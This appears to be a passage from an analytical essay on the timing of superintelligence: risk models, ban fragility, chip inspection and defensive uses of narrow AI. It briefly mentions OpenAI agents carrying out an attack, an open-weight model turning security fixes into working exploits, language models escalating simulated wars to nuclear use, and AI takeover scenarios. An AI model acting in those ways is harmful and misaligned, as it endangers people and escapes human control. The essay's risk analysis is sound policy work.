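Nothing in the simplest model explains why technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that technology makes people richer, and that richer people will give up more to stay alive. They imagine a planner who decides what share *x* of possible consumption people keep, and who gives up the rest for the sake of safety. The hazard is then

*h* = *cA*<sup>α</sup>*x*<sup>β</sup>

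where *c* is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. They assume that β is greater than α, so that people could reduce the hazard by keeping their consumption level and putting every further gain into safety.

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them, so they keep all of it and the hazard rises with technology. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have a better future to protect, so they give up a growing share of their consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have described pollution the same way. The planner need not care much about the distant future for this to happen, and in the main simulation discounts it by 2 percent a year.

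That simulation starts in 1949. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks around 2050, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. With these parameters, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. About nine tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard therefore comes after the peak, and the dangerous period lasts for centuries.

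Jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. On the same figures, a ten-year halt to all technological progress would lower it by about 0.6 points. In Binder's first example, ten years of waiting raised the chance of a good outcome by about 31 points. If alignment research during the halt produced a gain anywhere near that large, it would easily outweigh the extra state risk.

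The hopeful result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter, γ. If γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, so people gain less and less from extra consumption while the future they could lose stays valuable. If γ is 1 or less, well-being can grow forever, and even the best policy does not reduce the hazard fast enough to prevent an eventual catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with common estimates. But those estimates come from ordinary economic behaviour, and the model extends them to a society far richer than any economists have studied.

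Some evidence suggests that people buy more safety as they grow richer. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) cites studies showing that health has taken a growing share of research spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. Most of this spending protects the people who pay for it, whereas most of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to foreigners and later generations. Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly underestimates the relevant spending because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures against smaller disasters.

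The assumption of a single planner is harder to defend. One critic of Aschenbrenner's first version pointed out that a planner for the whole world would build no nuclear weapons. Governments build dangerous weapons because they fear rivals, and wealth does not remove that fear. A defender of the model replied that people's neglect of the distant future probably does more harm than their neglect of other countries. The critic answered that concern for the distant future can make rivalry worse, because each side then cares more about who controls that future. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared lasting totalitarian rule. This argument is especially relevant to superintelligence, which governments might race to build for similar reasons.

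### When each advance is a gamble

To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the yearly hazard by *v*<sup>ζ</sup>, where *v* is the speed of progress and ζ measures how strongly the hazard depends on it. If policy does not change, each level of technology then adds hazard in proportion to *v*<sup>ζ−1</sup>.

If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger but halves the time, so the total risk stays the same, as with the three experiments. Jones assumes ζ is 1 in his model of AI. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly danger and halves the time, so the total risk from the three experiments rises from 5.9 percent to 11.4 percent. That could happen if the experiments were so close together that people had no time to learn from one before starting the next.

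If a planner responds to the danger, faster progress raises total risk only when ζ is greater than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. But this higher limit applies only once people start giving up consumption for safety. In the simulation they start around 2050, and until then the limit is still 1. The result also assumes that one safety measure can protect against every experiment under way, as monitoring sewage for new diseases might. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this assumption does not fit safety equipment that each laboratory has to use.

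The December 2025 version puts the conclusion differently, arguing that some rate of technological growth minimises risk and that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes a passage on the case where the yearly danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. In that case, faster growth raises transition risk while it lowers state risk, so the safest rate may be finite. That rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

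An example shows why. Suppose people must cross a stretch of dangerous technology in *T* years, with a state risk of 0.1 percent a year and a transition risk for which ζ is 2. The cumulative hazard is 0.001*T* + *k*/*T*, where *k* sets the size of the transition risk. If *k* is 1.8, the risks are:

| Years taken | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
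| 30 | 3.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| 42 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.1% |
| 60 | 5.8% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| 120 | 11.3% | 1.5% | 12.6% |

Total risk is lowest when the two risks are equal, at about 42 years. If the transition risk were four times as large, the safest crossing would take twice as long. People who accept the model but estimate the risks differently could therefore disagree about whether progress is now too fast or too slow.

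### Whether a safe era will follow

The argument for speed depends on a safe era that Thorstad doubts will come. According to the *Summary* of his paper, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, but still finds it weak. Aschenbrenner's early model tied risk to consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Thorstad therefore sees no strong reason in the model to expect those risks to fall.

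Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model withstands this criticism because the hazard now rises with technology itself. This answers the objection about what causes the danger, but it does not show that safety spending will be effective enough to outpace new dangers, which they assume by setting β greater than α. Aschenbrenner's first version allowed for a world in which safety spending would not be effective enough and an eventual catastrophe might be unavoidable.

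Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster technological progress cannot reduce the chance of surviving indefinitely, at least when the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If the hazard eventually falls far enough, going faster raises that chance, and if it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. But even then, people would care how long they had. Stopping at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would give humanity about 1,000 years on average, whereas advancing quickly to a permanent hazard of 0.5 percent would give it little more than 200. They accept that faster growth can shorten humanity's expected future in such cases. Someone persuaded by Thorstad therefore has a reason to slow down, particularly if the lives of the next few generations count heavily.

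Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study a growing economy in which people may be unable to buy safety later. They expect transformative AI, which performs every economically valuable task better than people do, to take over the most important decisions, partly because firms that kept slower human decision-makers would lose to competitors. The economy might then grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. If the AI does not share human goals, extinction could follow at once, or later, when the AI gained a new capability or a chance event triggered a risk that had been building up.

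They find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would spend a great deal to reduce the danger, and might prefer not to build such an AI unless the risk could be reduced to zero. That result changes only if well-being can grow without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also rely on limited well-being, but they find that it makes growth safer, because people who have enough spend further wealth on protection. The two papers differ on whether people keep the power to do so. After an irreversible takeover, people could not use their wealth to correct a mistake.

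### The speed of biological research

Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, examines the problem for science as a whole. Research makes people richer and healthier, but faster research may also let terrorists design deadly viruses sooner. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If there were no risk of extinction, the new dangers would have to kill about 0.15 percent of the population each year to outweigh the benefits. At today's population, that is about 12 million deaths a year, far more than forecasters expect.

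Including the risk of extinction changes the result. Clancy estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that the experts put the yearly risk of extinction at 140 times the superforecasters' figure. If the experts are right and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, one version of his model implies that science should not be sped up. With the superforecasters' figure, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the model to imply this. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He considers only whether to speed science up, and does not propose slowing it down.

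The tournament also provides some evidence about whether biological danger will rise and then fall. Forecasters estimated the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years, by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. The survival formula turns their median answers into these yearly rates:

| Period | Engineered pathogen, experts | Engineered pathogen, superforecasters | Other pathogen, experts | Other pathogen, superforecasters |
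|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.36% | 0.06% | 0.21% | 0.06% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.04% |

The experts' implied annual risk from engineered pathogens more than doubles after 2030 and falls by about six sevenths after 2050, which looks like a time of perils. But their risk from other pathogens also rises and falls, though less sharply, and there is no obvious reason for natural outbreaks to become more common in the 2030s. Part of the pattern may come from people giving similar answers for 2050 and 2100 without working out what those answers imply for each year. The superforecasters expect the risk from engineered pathogens to double and then stay roughly level, so on their view speeding through the dangerous decades would gain little.

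### Stopping one technology while the others advance

Some readers have taken Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work as an argument against slowing AI. The newsletter Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". It argues, for example, that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces exposure to risk. This is true only if the danger comes from the time between steps. If the danger comes from the steps themselves, moving faster leaves the total risk unchanged at best, and increases it if researchers have less time to make each step safe.

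Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more careful, writing that the basic result applies only to "a perfectly balanced acceleration" of everything that affects the hazard. To show how it can fail, they suppose that safety improves with calendar time regardless of technology, so the hazard after *t* years is *A*/(1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup>. If technology, *A*, grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard is finite and humanity may survive indefinitely. If it grows in proportion to 1 + *t* or faster, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

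Public deliberation probably resembles this example, since faster AI progress does not make voters and governments decide faster. Alignment research resembles it only partly, because better models also help researchers. The paper also notes that people may reduce pandemic risk more by supporting vaccines and discouraging technologies that help to engineer pathogens than by speeding or slowing all research. A ban on superintelligence alone is similarly selective, so the paper's result does not count for or against it.

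People may not be able to hold one technology back for long. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years. Clancy thinks a delay of even several years could be valuable if transformative AI is near. Superintelligence may also be easier to separate than von Neumann's examples, if building it still takes large amounts of specialised computing equipment.

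The main dangers of a tool-only period differ in how much they depend on time and on technology. Nuclear danger builds up mostly with time, so faster progress would help only if it ended the danger sooner, for example through an aligned superintelligence that kept the peace. Governments can also lower the yearly risk politically, without new technology.

The danger from engineered pathogens depends mostly on what biologists know how to do and how many people can do it. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over a century implies a risk of about 1.0 percent over a 30-year ban. If tool AI doubled the speed of biological research and each advance carried its own risk, the ban would include 60 years' worth of advances, and the risk would be about 2.0 percent. Those advances might have come later anyway, but if an aligned superintelligence could have made them safe, making them before it existed would add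 to the total risk. If the danger instead peaks and then falls as defences improve, faster research might shorten the dangerous period. Tool AI could also speed up defences selectively, which would be better than speeding up all of biology.

A pause in biology research would prevent further dangerous methods from spreading, but people would keep the ones they already have.

The risk from superintelligence comes mostly from building it, while AI systems already in use add danger every year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes both dangers in a model of AI development. Slowing development adds months of exposure to existing systems and does not by itself reduce the risk of each advance.

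## Could a restriction on superintelligence last while AI keeps spreading?

A ban on superintelligence would have to hold for as long as people deliberate. Meanwhile, better algorithms and cheaper chips would make superintelligence easier to build, so more governments and companies, and eventually small groups, could break the ban. The risk of someone breaking it would probably grow every year, while nuclear risk might stay level for decades.

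### How building gets easier

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation developers need each year to train a model to a given level. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that the computation needed halves about every eight months. Amodei guessed in 2025 that it falls about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, and put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also reports rapid progress but warns against trusting the exact numbers.

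Even the threefold rate would soon weaken a limit on computation. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is 500 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability kept falling threefold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 within the limit in less than six years.

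Developers who follow the leaders may progress much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation anyone had used to reach each level on a capability index. Weighting the levels by judgement, it estimates a 60-fold fall each year, which would close a 500-fold gap in about 18 months. A critic in the online discussion thought 60-fold was too high, but also thought the threefold rate from pretraining studies was too low because those studies leave out distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. The lower rates are more relevant to a strict ban, since nobody would be ahead of today's frontier for others to copy. The higher rates suggest how quickly other developers could reach today's frontier.

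Much of that spread happens through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. The gap in cyberattack skills was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings up to October 2026. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but even doubling the gap in general capability would leave it well under a year. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

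A treaty could stop developers from releasing new open-weight models, but it could not recall the copies people already have. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Such models would remain available throughout a tool-only period, and the later the ban began, the more capable they would be.

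The stock of chips is also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips (the rate at which they can move data) has grown 4.1-fold a year. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 70. If governments banned large training runs but let companies keep buying chips to run existing models, a country that later broke the ban would have far more computing power than any country has today.

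### What inspectors could check

Chips are easier to inspect than ideas because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

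Running at a combined speed of roughly 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, 16 of these chips would take about three years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If algorithms improved threefold a year for four years, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues write that the clusters inspectors must monitor would shrink threefold each year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

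Sudden advances would give even less warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The treaty's ban on research is partly meant to prevent such surprises. Scher and his co-authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the banned work, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research.

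Plan A relies on openness instead, on the view that algorithms are too hard to contain. It would require companies to publish their research and would steer them towards improving models mainly with more chips, which governments can count. Companies would also have less reason to race for discoveries they couldn't keep to themselves. Critics reply that if researchers published a method efficient enough to work on modest hardware, everyone would have it at once, including people with open-weight models to improve, and no government could take it back.

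This problem is more serious if the gains work at small scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* distinguishes improvements that save the same proportion of computation in a run of any size from those whose savings change with the size of the run. One reader who largely agreed with Plan A's approach guessed that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a small secret project could use little of the published research; otherwise, Plan A would help the projects it is meant to prevent.

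Both plans also leave many chips in existence, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government that broke the agreement might therefore build superintelligence quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more, but people would lose many safe uses of AI. Some critics of Plan A favour dismantling the supply chain anyway. A co-author of the plan replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips might gain a great deal over countries that had stopped developing AI, whereas it would gain little over the openly developed AI in Plan A.

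Countries outside an agreement could also undermine it. Scher and his co-authors think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up. They propose pressuring other states with export controls and sanctions, and disrupting their projects if necessary, but admit that they cannot predict how well this would work. Leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk that a secret project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

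### The timing model with a ban that can fail

Binder's model can include this choice once it is extended to a ban that can break down. The extension is not Binder's own, and the numbers are illustrative, because no comparable ban has a record from which to estimate a failure rate. As before, *d* is the yearly failure rate, and *p* and *q* are the chances that a planned launch and a hurried one succeed. If people plan to launch in year *T*, the chance of a good outcome is

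*P*(*T*) = exp(−(*h* + *d*)*T*) × *p*(*T*) + ∫ *d* × exp(−(*h* + *d*)*t*) × *q*(*t*) d*t*

where the integral runs from now until year *T*. The first term covers the case in which both humanity and the ban last until the planned date. The second adds up the chances that the ban fails earlier and the hurried launch still goes well. Dividing the earlier rule for when to keep waiting by *p* gives the condition for the best date:

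*p*′/*p* = *h* + *d*(1 − *q*/*p*)

A fragile ban acts like an additional background hazard, equal to the ban's failure rate multiplied by the fraction by which haste reduces the chance of success.

Suppose the ban fails at a rate of 5 percent a year and the haste that follows halves the chance of success. This adds a hazard of 2.5 percent a year, which is 25 times the background hazard of 0.1 percent in Binder's first example. If the risk is 50 percent today and safety progress reduces it by 10 percent a year, people should wait about 9 years and accept a risk of about 21 percent. Under a secure ban, they should wait 39 years. The table shows how the result changes with the failure rate.

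| Yearly failure rate of the ban | Highest risk worth accepting | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome at the best date | Chance if people plan to wait 39 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 39 years | 95% | 95% |
| 1% | 6% | 22 years | 82% | 78% |
| 2% | 10% | 16 years | 74% | 66% |
| 5% | 21% | 9 years | 62% | 48% |
| 10% | 34% | 4 years | 54% | 38% |
| 20% | 50% | Launch at once | 50% | 33% |

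At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, planning to wait 39 years would be slightly worse than launching today. The ban would have only a 14 percent chance of lasting that long, so superintelligence would most likely arrive through a hurried launch.

In this example, the fragility of the ban matters far more than the other dangers. Removing every nuclear, biological and natural risk would lengthen the best wait by less than four months, whereas halving the ban's failure rate to 2.5 percent would lengthen it by more than five years. Making hurried launches safer would have a similar effect. If haste reduced the chance of success by a tenth instead of by half, the best wait would be about 22 years even if the failure rate stayed at 5 percent. Governments could help make hurried launches safer by agreeing in advance on what to do if the ban collapsed, and by sharing safety research with rivals.

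The restriction's failure rate would probably rise, because building superintelligence would keep getting easier. If the rate started at 1 percent a year and doubled every five years, the best wait would be about 10 years, compared with 22 if it stayed at 1 percent. Inspectors might offset some of this rise if they became better at finding chips and hidden projects.

Accepting a 21 percent risk of catastrophe is a terrible choice, and it comes out best in the model only because the failure rate is held fixed. Governments facing such a choice should first try to strengthen the ban. In the model, a failed ban also leads immediately to superintelligence, but if a defector still needed ten years to build it, other countries would have time to restore the agreement.

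### Pacing with a rival a year behind

A shorter delay would not have to last for decades, but it may end before safety research is finished. Gan studies this problem for a leading AI company whose government promises that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no advance in capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

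In Gan's model, the monthly hazard is

(*a* + *bv*) × exp(−*S*)

where *a* is the hazard from operating the current model and *b* is the hazard of each step in capability. The speed of advance is *v*, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Safety research lowers both kinds of hazard, and adding about 0.69 to *S* halves them.

Gan's numerical scenario runs from full automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The most capable model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling of about 5 percent a month. Safety researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times, and each halving would take 2.9 months even with all of the company's computing power. That adds up to about 17 of the 30 months available with the 12-month allowance. If safety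 research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule could both keep the hazard under the ceiling and finish within the 30 months.

The plan Gan examines most closely starts with a year of only safety research. The company's computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of it instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, which Gan calls the productivity bound, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers would receive no service until the 30 months were over.

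Gan says these inputs are judgments. The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, while surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from the project's judgment that strict risk limits would lower the danger from 75 to about 40 percent. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If half of what researchers learned from early models stopped applying to later ones, the plan would need more productive research than the scenario assumes. If the research achieved nothing, one rule that slows development would raise the risk by about five percentage points, because people would spend longer with dangerous models.

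Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rule, and he treats the rival only as a fixed limit on delay. The 8 percent therefore leaves out the chance that the rival itself causes a catastrophe.

The computing power that accumulates during a pause could make the later advance safer or more dangerous. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, because the company then passes through the dangerous stages faster. This assumes that the hazard of each step doesn't depend on how quickly people take it. If haste makes each step more dangerous, the accumulated computing power could increase the total risk after the pause. That is more likely after a treaty collapses than after a planned pause.

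### Limits that change with the evidence

A ban can also fail because the governments that imposed it stop believing in it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines how to design a rule that officials would have no reason to drop. In its model, a company can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which cannot be undone, or by waiting for more information, which delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm or more about gains than society does.

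Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the level of the technology that rises over time at a rate that depends on the evidence. The company may move more slowly than the cap allows. If a company that is more willing to take risks than society still holds back, it has probably learned something discouraging or sees value in waiting for news, and society benefits from its caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however willing it is to take risks.

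They also prove that it is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never want to replace later. This is an advantage over a ban with a fixed end date, which officials might want to abandon or extend once they learned more. A tool-only period could use the same principle if governments agreed in advance which findings would tighten the limit and which would relax it.

The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap. Internationally, the danger comes from companies and governments that hide their work or never accept the limit, and a better rule would not help inspectors find them. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them. In the June 2026 version of their paper, a month before OpenAI's agents carried out their attack, they also judged that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments had been premature,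 because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

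## Could tool AI make the waiting period safer?

During a tool-only period, people could use narrow AI against other catastrophic risks. If that lowered the background hazard, they could deliberate for longer at the same total risk. Some of these tools already work, but such protections have usually taken many years to come into general use.

### Speeding up protection

The general strategy, which Bostrom named differential technological development in 2002, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors to come before new biological weapons. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early precedent in ancient China. The followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught threatened cities how to defend themselves, hoping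 to make wars of conquest impractical.

Bostrom offered the strategy partly because he doubted that bans would work. He thought nobody could completely enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach might be fatal. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this is too dismissive, since a door lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. A tool-only period would combine the two approaches by banning one technology and speeding up work on defences against the others. Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence, because it could help with the other dangers. Nielsen replies that it might help attackers more than defenders.

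Jonas Sandbrink, Sandberg and their co-authors developed the idea of differential technology development in a 2022 preprint. They describe three kinds of technology that reduce risk: safety features that make a dangerous technology less harmful, defences against its effects, and substitutes that do the same job with less danger. Tool AI could be both a substitute for superintelligence and a source of defences. In the post announcing the paper, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they saw merit in also counting methods and institutions as technology. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* quotes an even wider version, in which the science and philosophy of AI safety should advance faster than AI capabilities.

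Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a larger audience in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He called his version d/acc, for defensive accelerationism, and wanted people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack without concentrating power. In a January 2025 follow-up, he accepted that people might also have to slow the dangerous technologies. Among other measures, he discussed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to gain time to prepare.

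Nielsen, a scientist who once worked on AI, shares the aim but doubts that people can always tell defensive technologies from threatening ones. When Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield in the 1980s, many analysts feared that it would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine could help an army that planned to spread the disease.

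*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) argues that markets supply some kinds of safety much better than others. It gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Companies respond less well when the harm is slow or falls on strangers. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which sometimes killed their customers, with chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and governments needed an international treaty to end the use of those chemicals. Protection against pandemics and nuclear war is mostly the kind of safety that markets supply poorly.

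His most serious worry is that someone will discover an easy way to cause a catastrophe that no defence can stop. People could protect themselves only by avoiding the line of research that leads to it.

### Biological defences

Detecting an outbreak early can leave health officials with far fewer cases to trace. If cases double every three days, they multiply 128-fold in three weeks, so officials who notice the outbreak three weeks sooner have less than one percent as many.

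The US Naval Research Laboratory has developed portable equipment that identifies pathogens in under 30 minutes by reading their genetic material, and can detect previously unknown threats. DVIDS's *Joint Service Program Delivers Genetic Intelligence for the Modern Battlefield* reports that the armed forces are introducing it in stages, and that the laboratory has worked on sequencing for more than a decade. AI-based detection is less proven. Homeland Security News Wire lists a November 2026 report on Radical Numerics, a start-up that says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens offline. Several countries already test sewage for known viruses. A more ambitious proposal is to routinely sequence all the genetic material in sewage across many cities, to detect unfamiliar pathogens before hospitals notice them.

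Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the most developed safeguard. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and those that screen compare each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that makes DNA to order, calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system", in which a company that skips the checks may win the sale.

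US rules on nucleic acid screening have developed slowly. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). An executive order then made screening a condition of federal research funding, and another withdrew that condition in mid-2025. In GEN's *Open Letter* of June 2026, scientists and former White House officials called for a mandatory rule.

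The White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, which will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.) Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

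- check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that a federal standards agency has verified
- verify their customers and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also requires laboratory machines that make DNA to run only jobs that verified software has approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

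These rules do not cover privately funded laboratories, and Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would include them. The United States will have taken 17 years to move from voluntary guidance to a binding rule for part of its market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening if they need it to sell to American customers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, found that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, still have no explicit obligation to screen.

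AI has meanwhile made screening harder. A study published in October 2025 showed in computer tests that some proteins redesigned by AI could escape screening software, although the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared. Defenders moved first in this case, but that depended on the researchers warning the companies before publishing.

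Sentinel Bio, a funder, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, its staff members Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) accept that many current screening procedures may need further repairs because of AI agents, and that screening might one day become too weak to remain a priority.

Designing a vaccine can take far less time than testing it. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise a fully tested vaccine until December. AI that designs vaccines faster would therefore save only days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would require researchers to develop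 and test prototypes against whole families of viruses in advance, and manufacturers to keep factories ready. AI could help choose the prototypes, but people would still have to test them and pay for the factories.

### Repairing software

The evidence for defensive AI is strongest in cyber security. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The seven finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $150 per task. AI models have become much better at this work since then.

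A security fix protects only the people who install it. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in English hospitals. AI may have made delays in installing fixes more dangerous. The open-weight model that turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks did so before users had received the updates. Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders most if they can also install fixes faster, which is difficult in hospitals and power stations that cannot easily shut down their systems.

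Better software would probably reduce the risk of extinction only slightly, since cyberattacks account for little of that risk. It could do more to support a ban on superintelligence, by protecting the weights of powerful models from theft and inspectors' equipment from tampering.

### Nuclear verification and warning

Image-recognition software can already help inspectors look for weapons sites. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri used it to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. Analysts using the software were about as accurate as analysts searching by eye, and took 42 minutes instead of 60 hours.

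Governments have had good monitoring technology for decades without reaching the agreements it could support. An international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The network is meant to monitor a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Satellites also cannot count the warheads stored inside a building. Inspectors need access to do that, and governments can refuse it.

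AI might make early-warning systems more reliable by comparing signals from many sensors. In November 1979, an American training program fed a simulated Soviet attack into the live warning system, and officers discovered the mistake when they checked satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. Software could make such checks faster. But developers could not train it on data from a real nuclear attack, because no modern warning system has ever recorded one. Officers with only minutes to decide might also trust a high-confidence result too much.

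Using AI further up the chain of command could raise the danger. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of simulated countries and found that all of them sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and a simulation is weak evidence of how a government would use AI in a real crisis. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify this.

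Inspection also conflicts with deterrence, because software that finds missile launchers for inspectors can find them for an attacker. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the research organisation RAND warned in 2018 that a country might feel pressure to use its weapons early if it feared that AI could help an enemy locate and destroy them.

### How much longer people could wait

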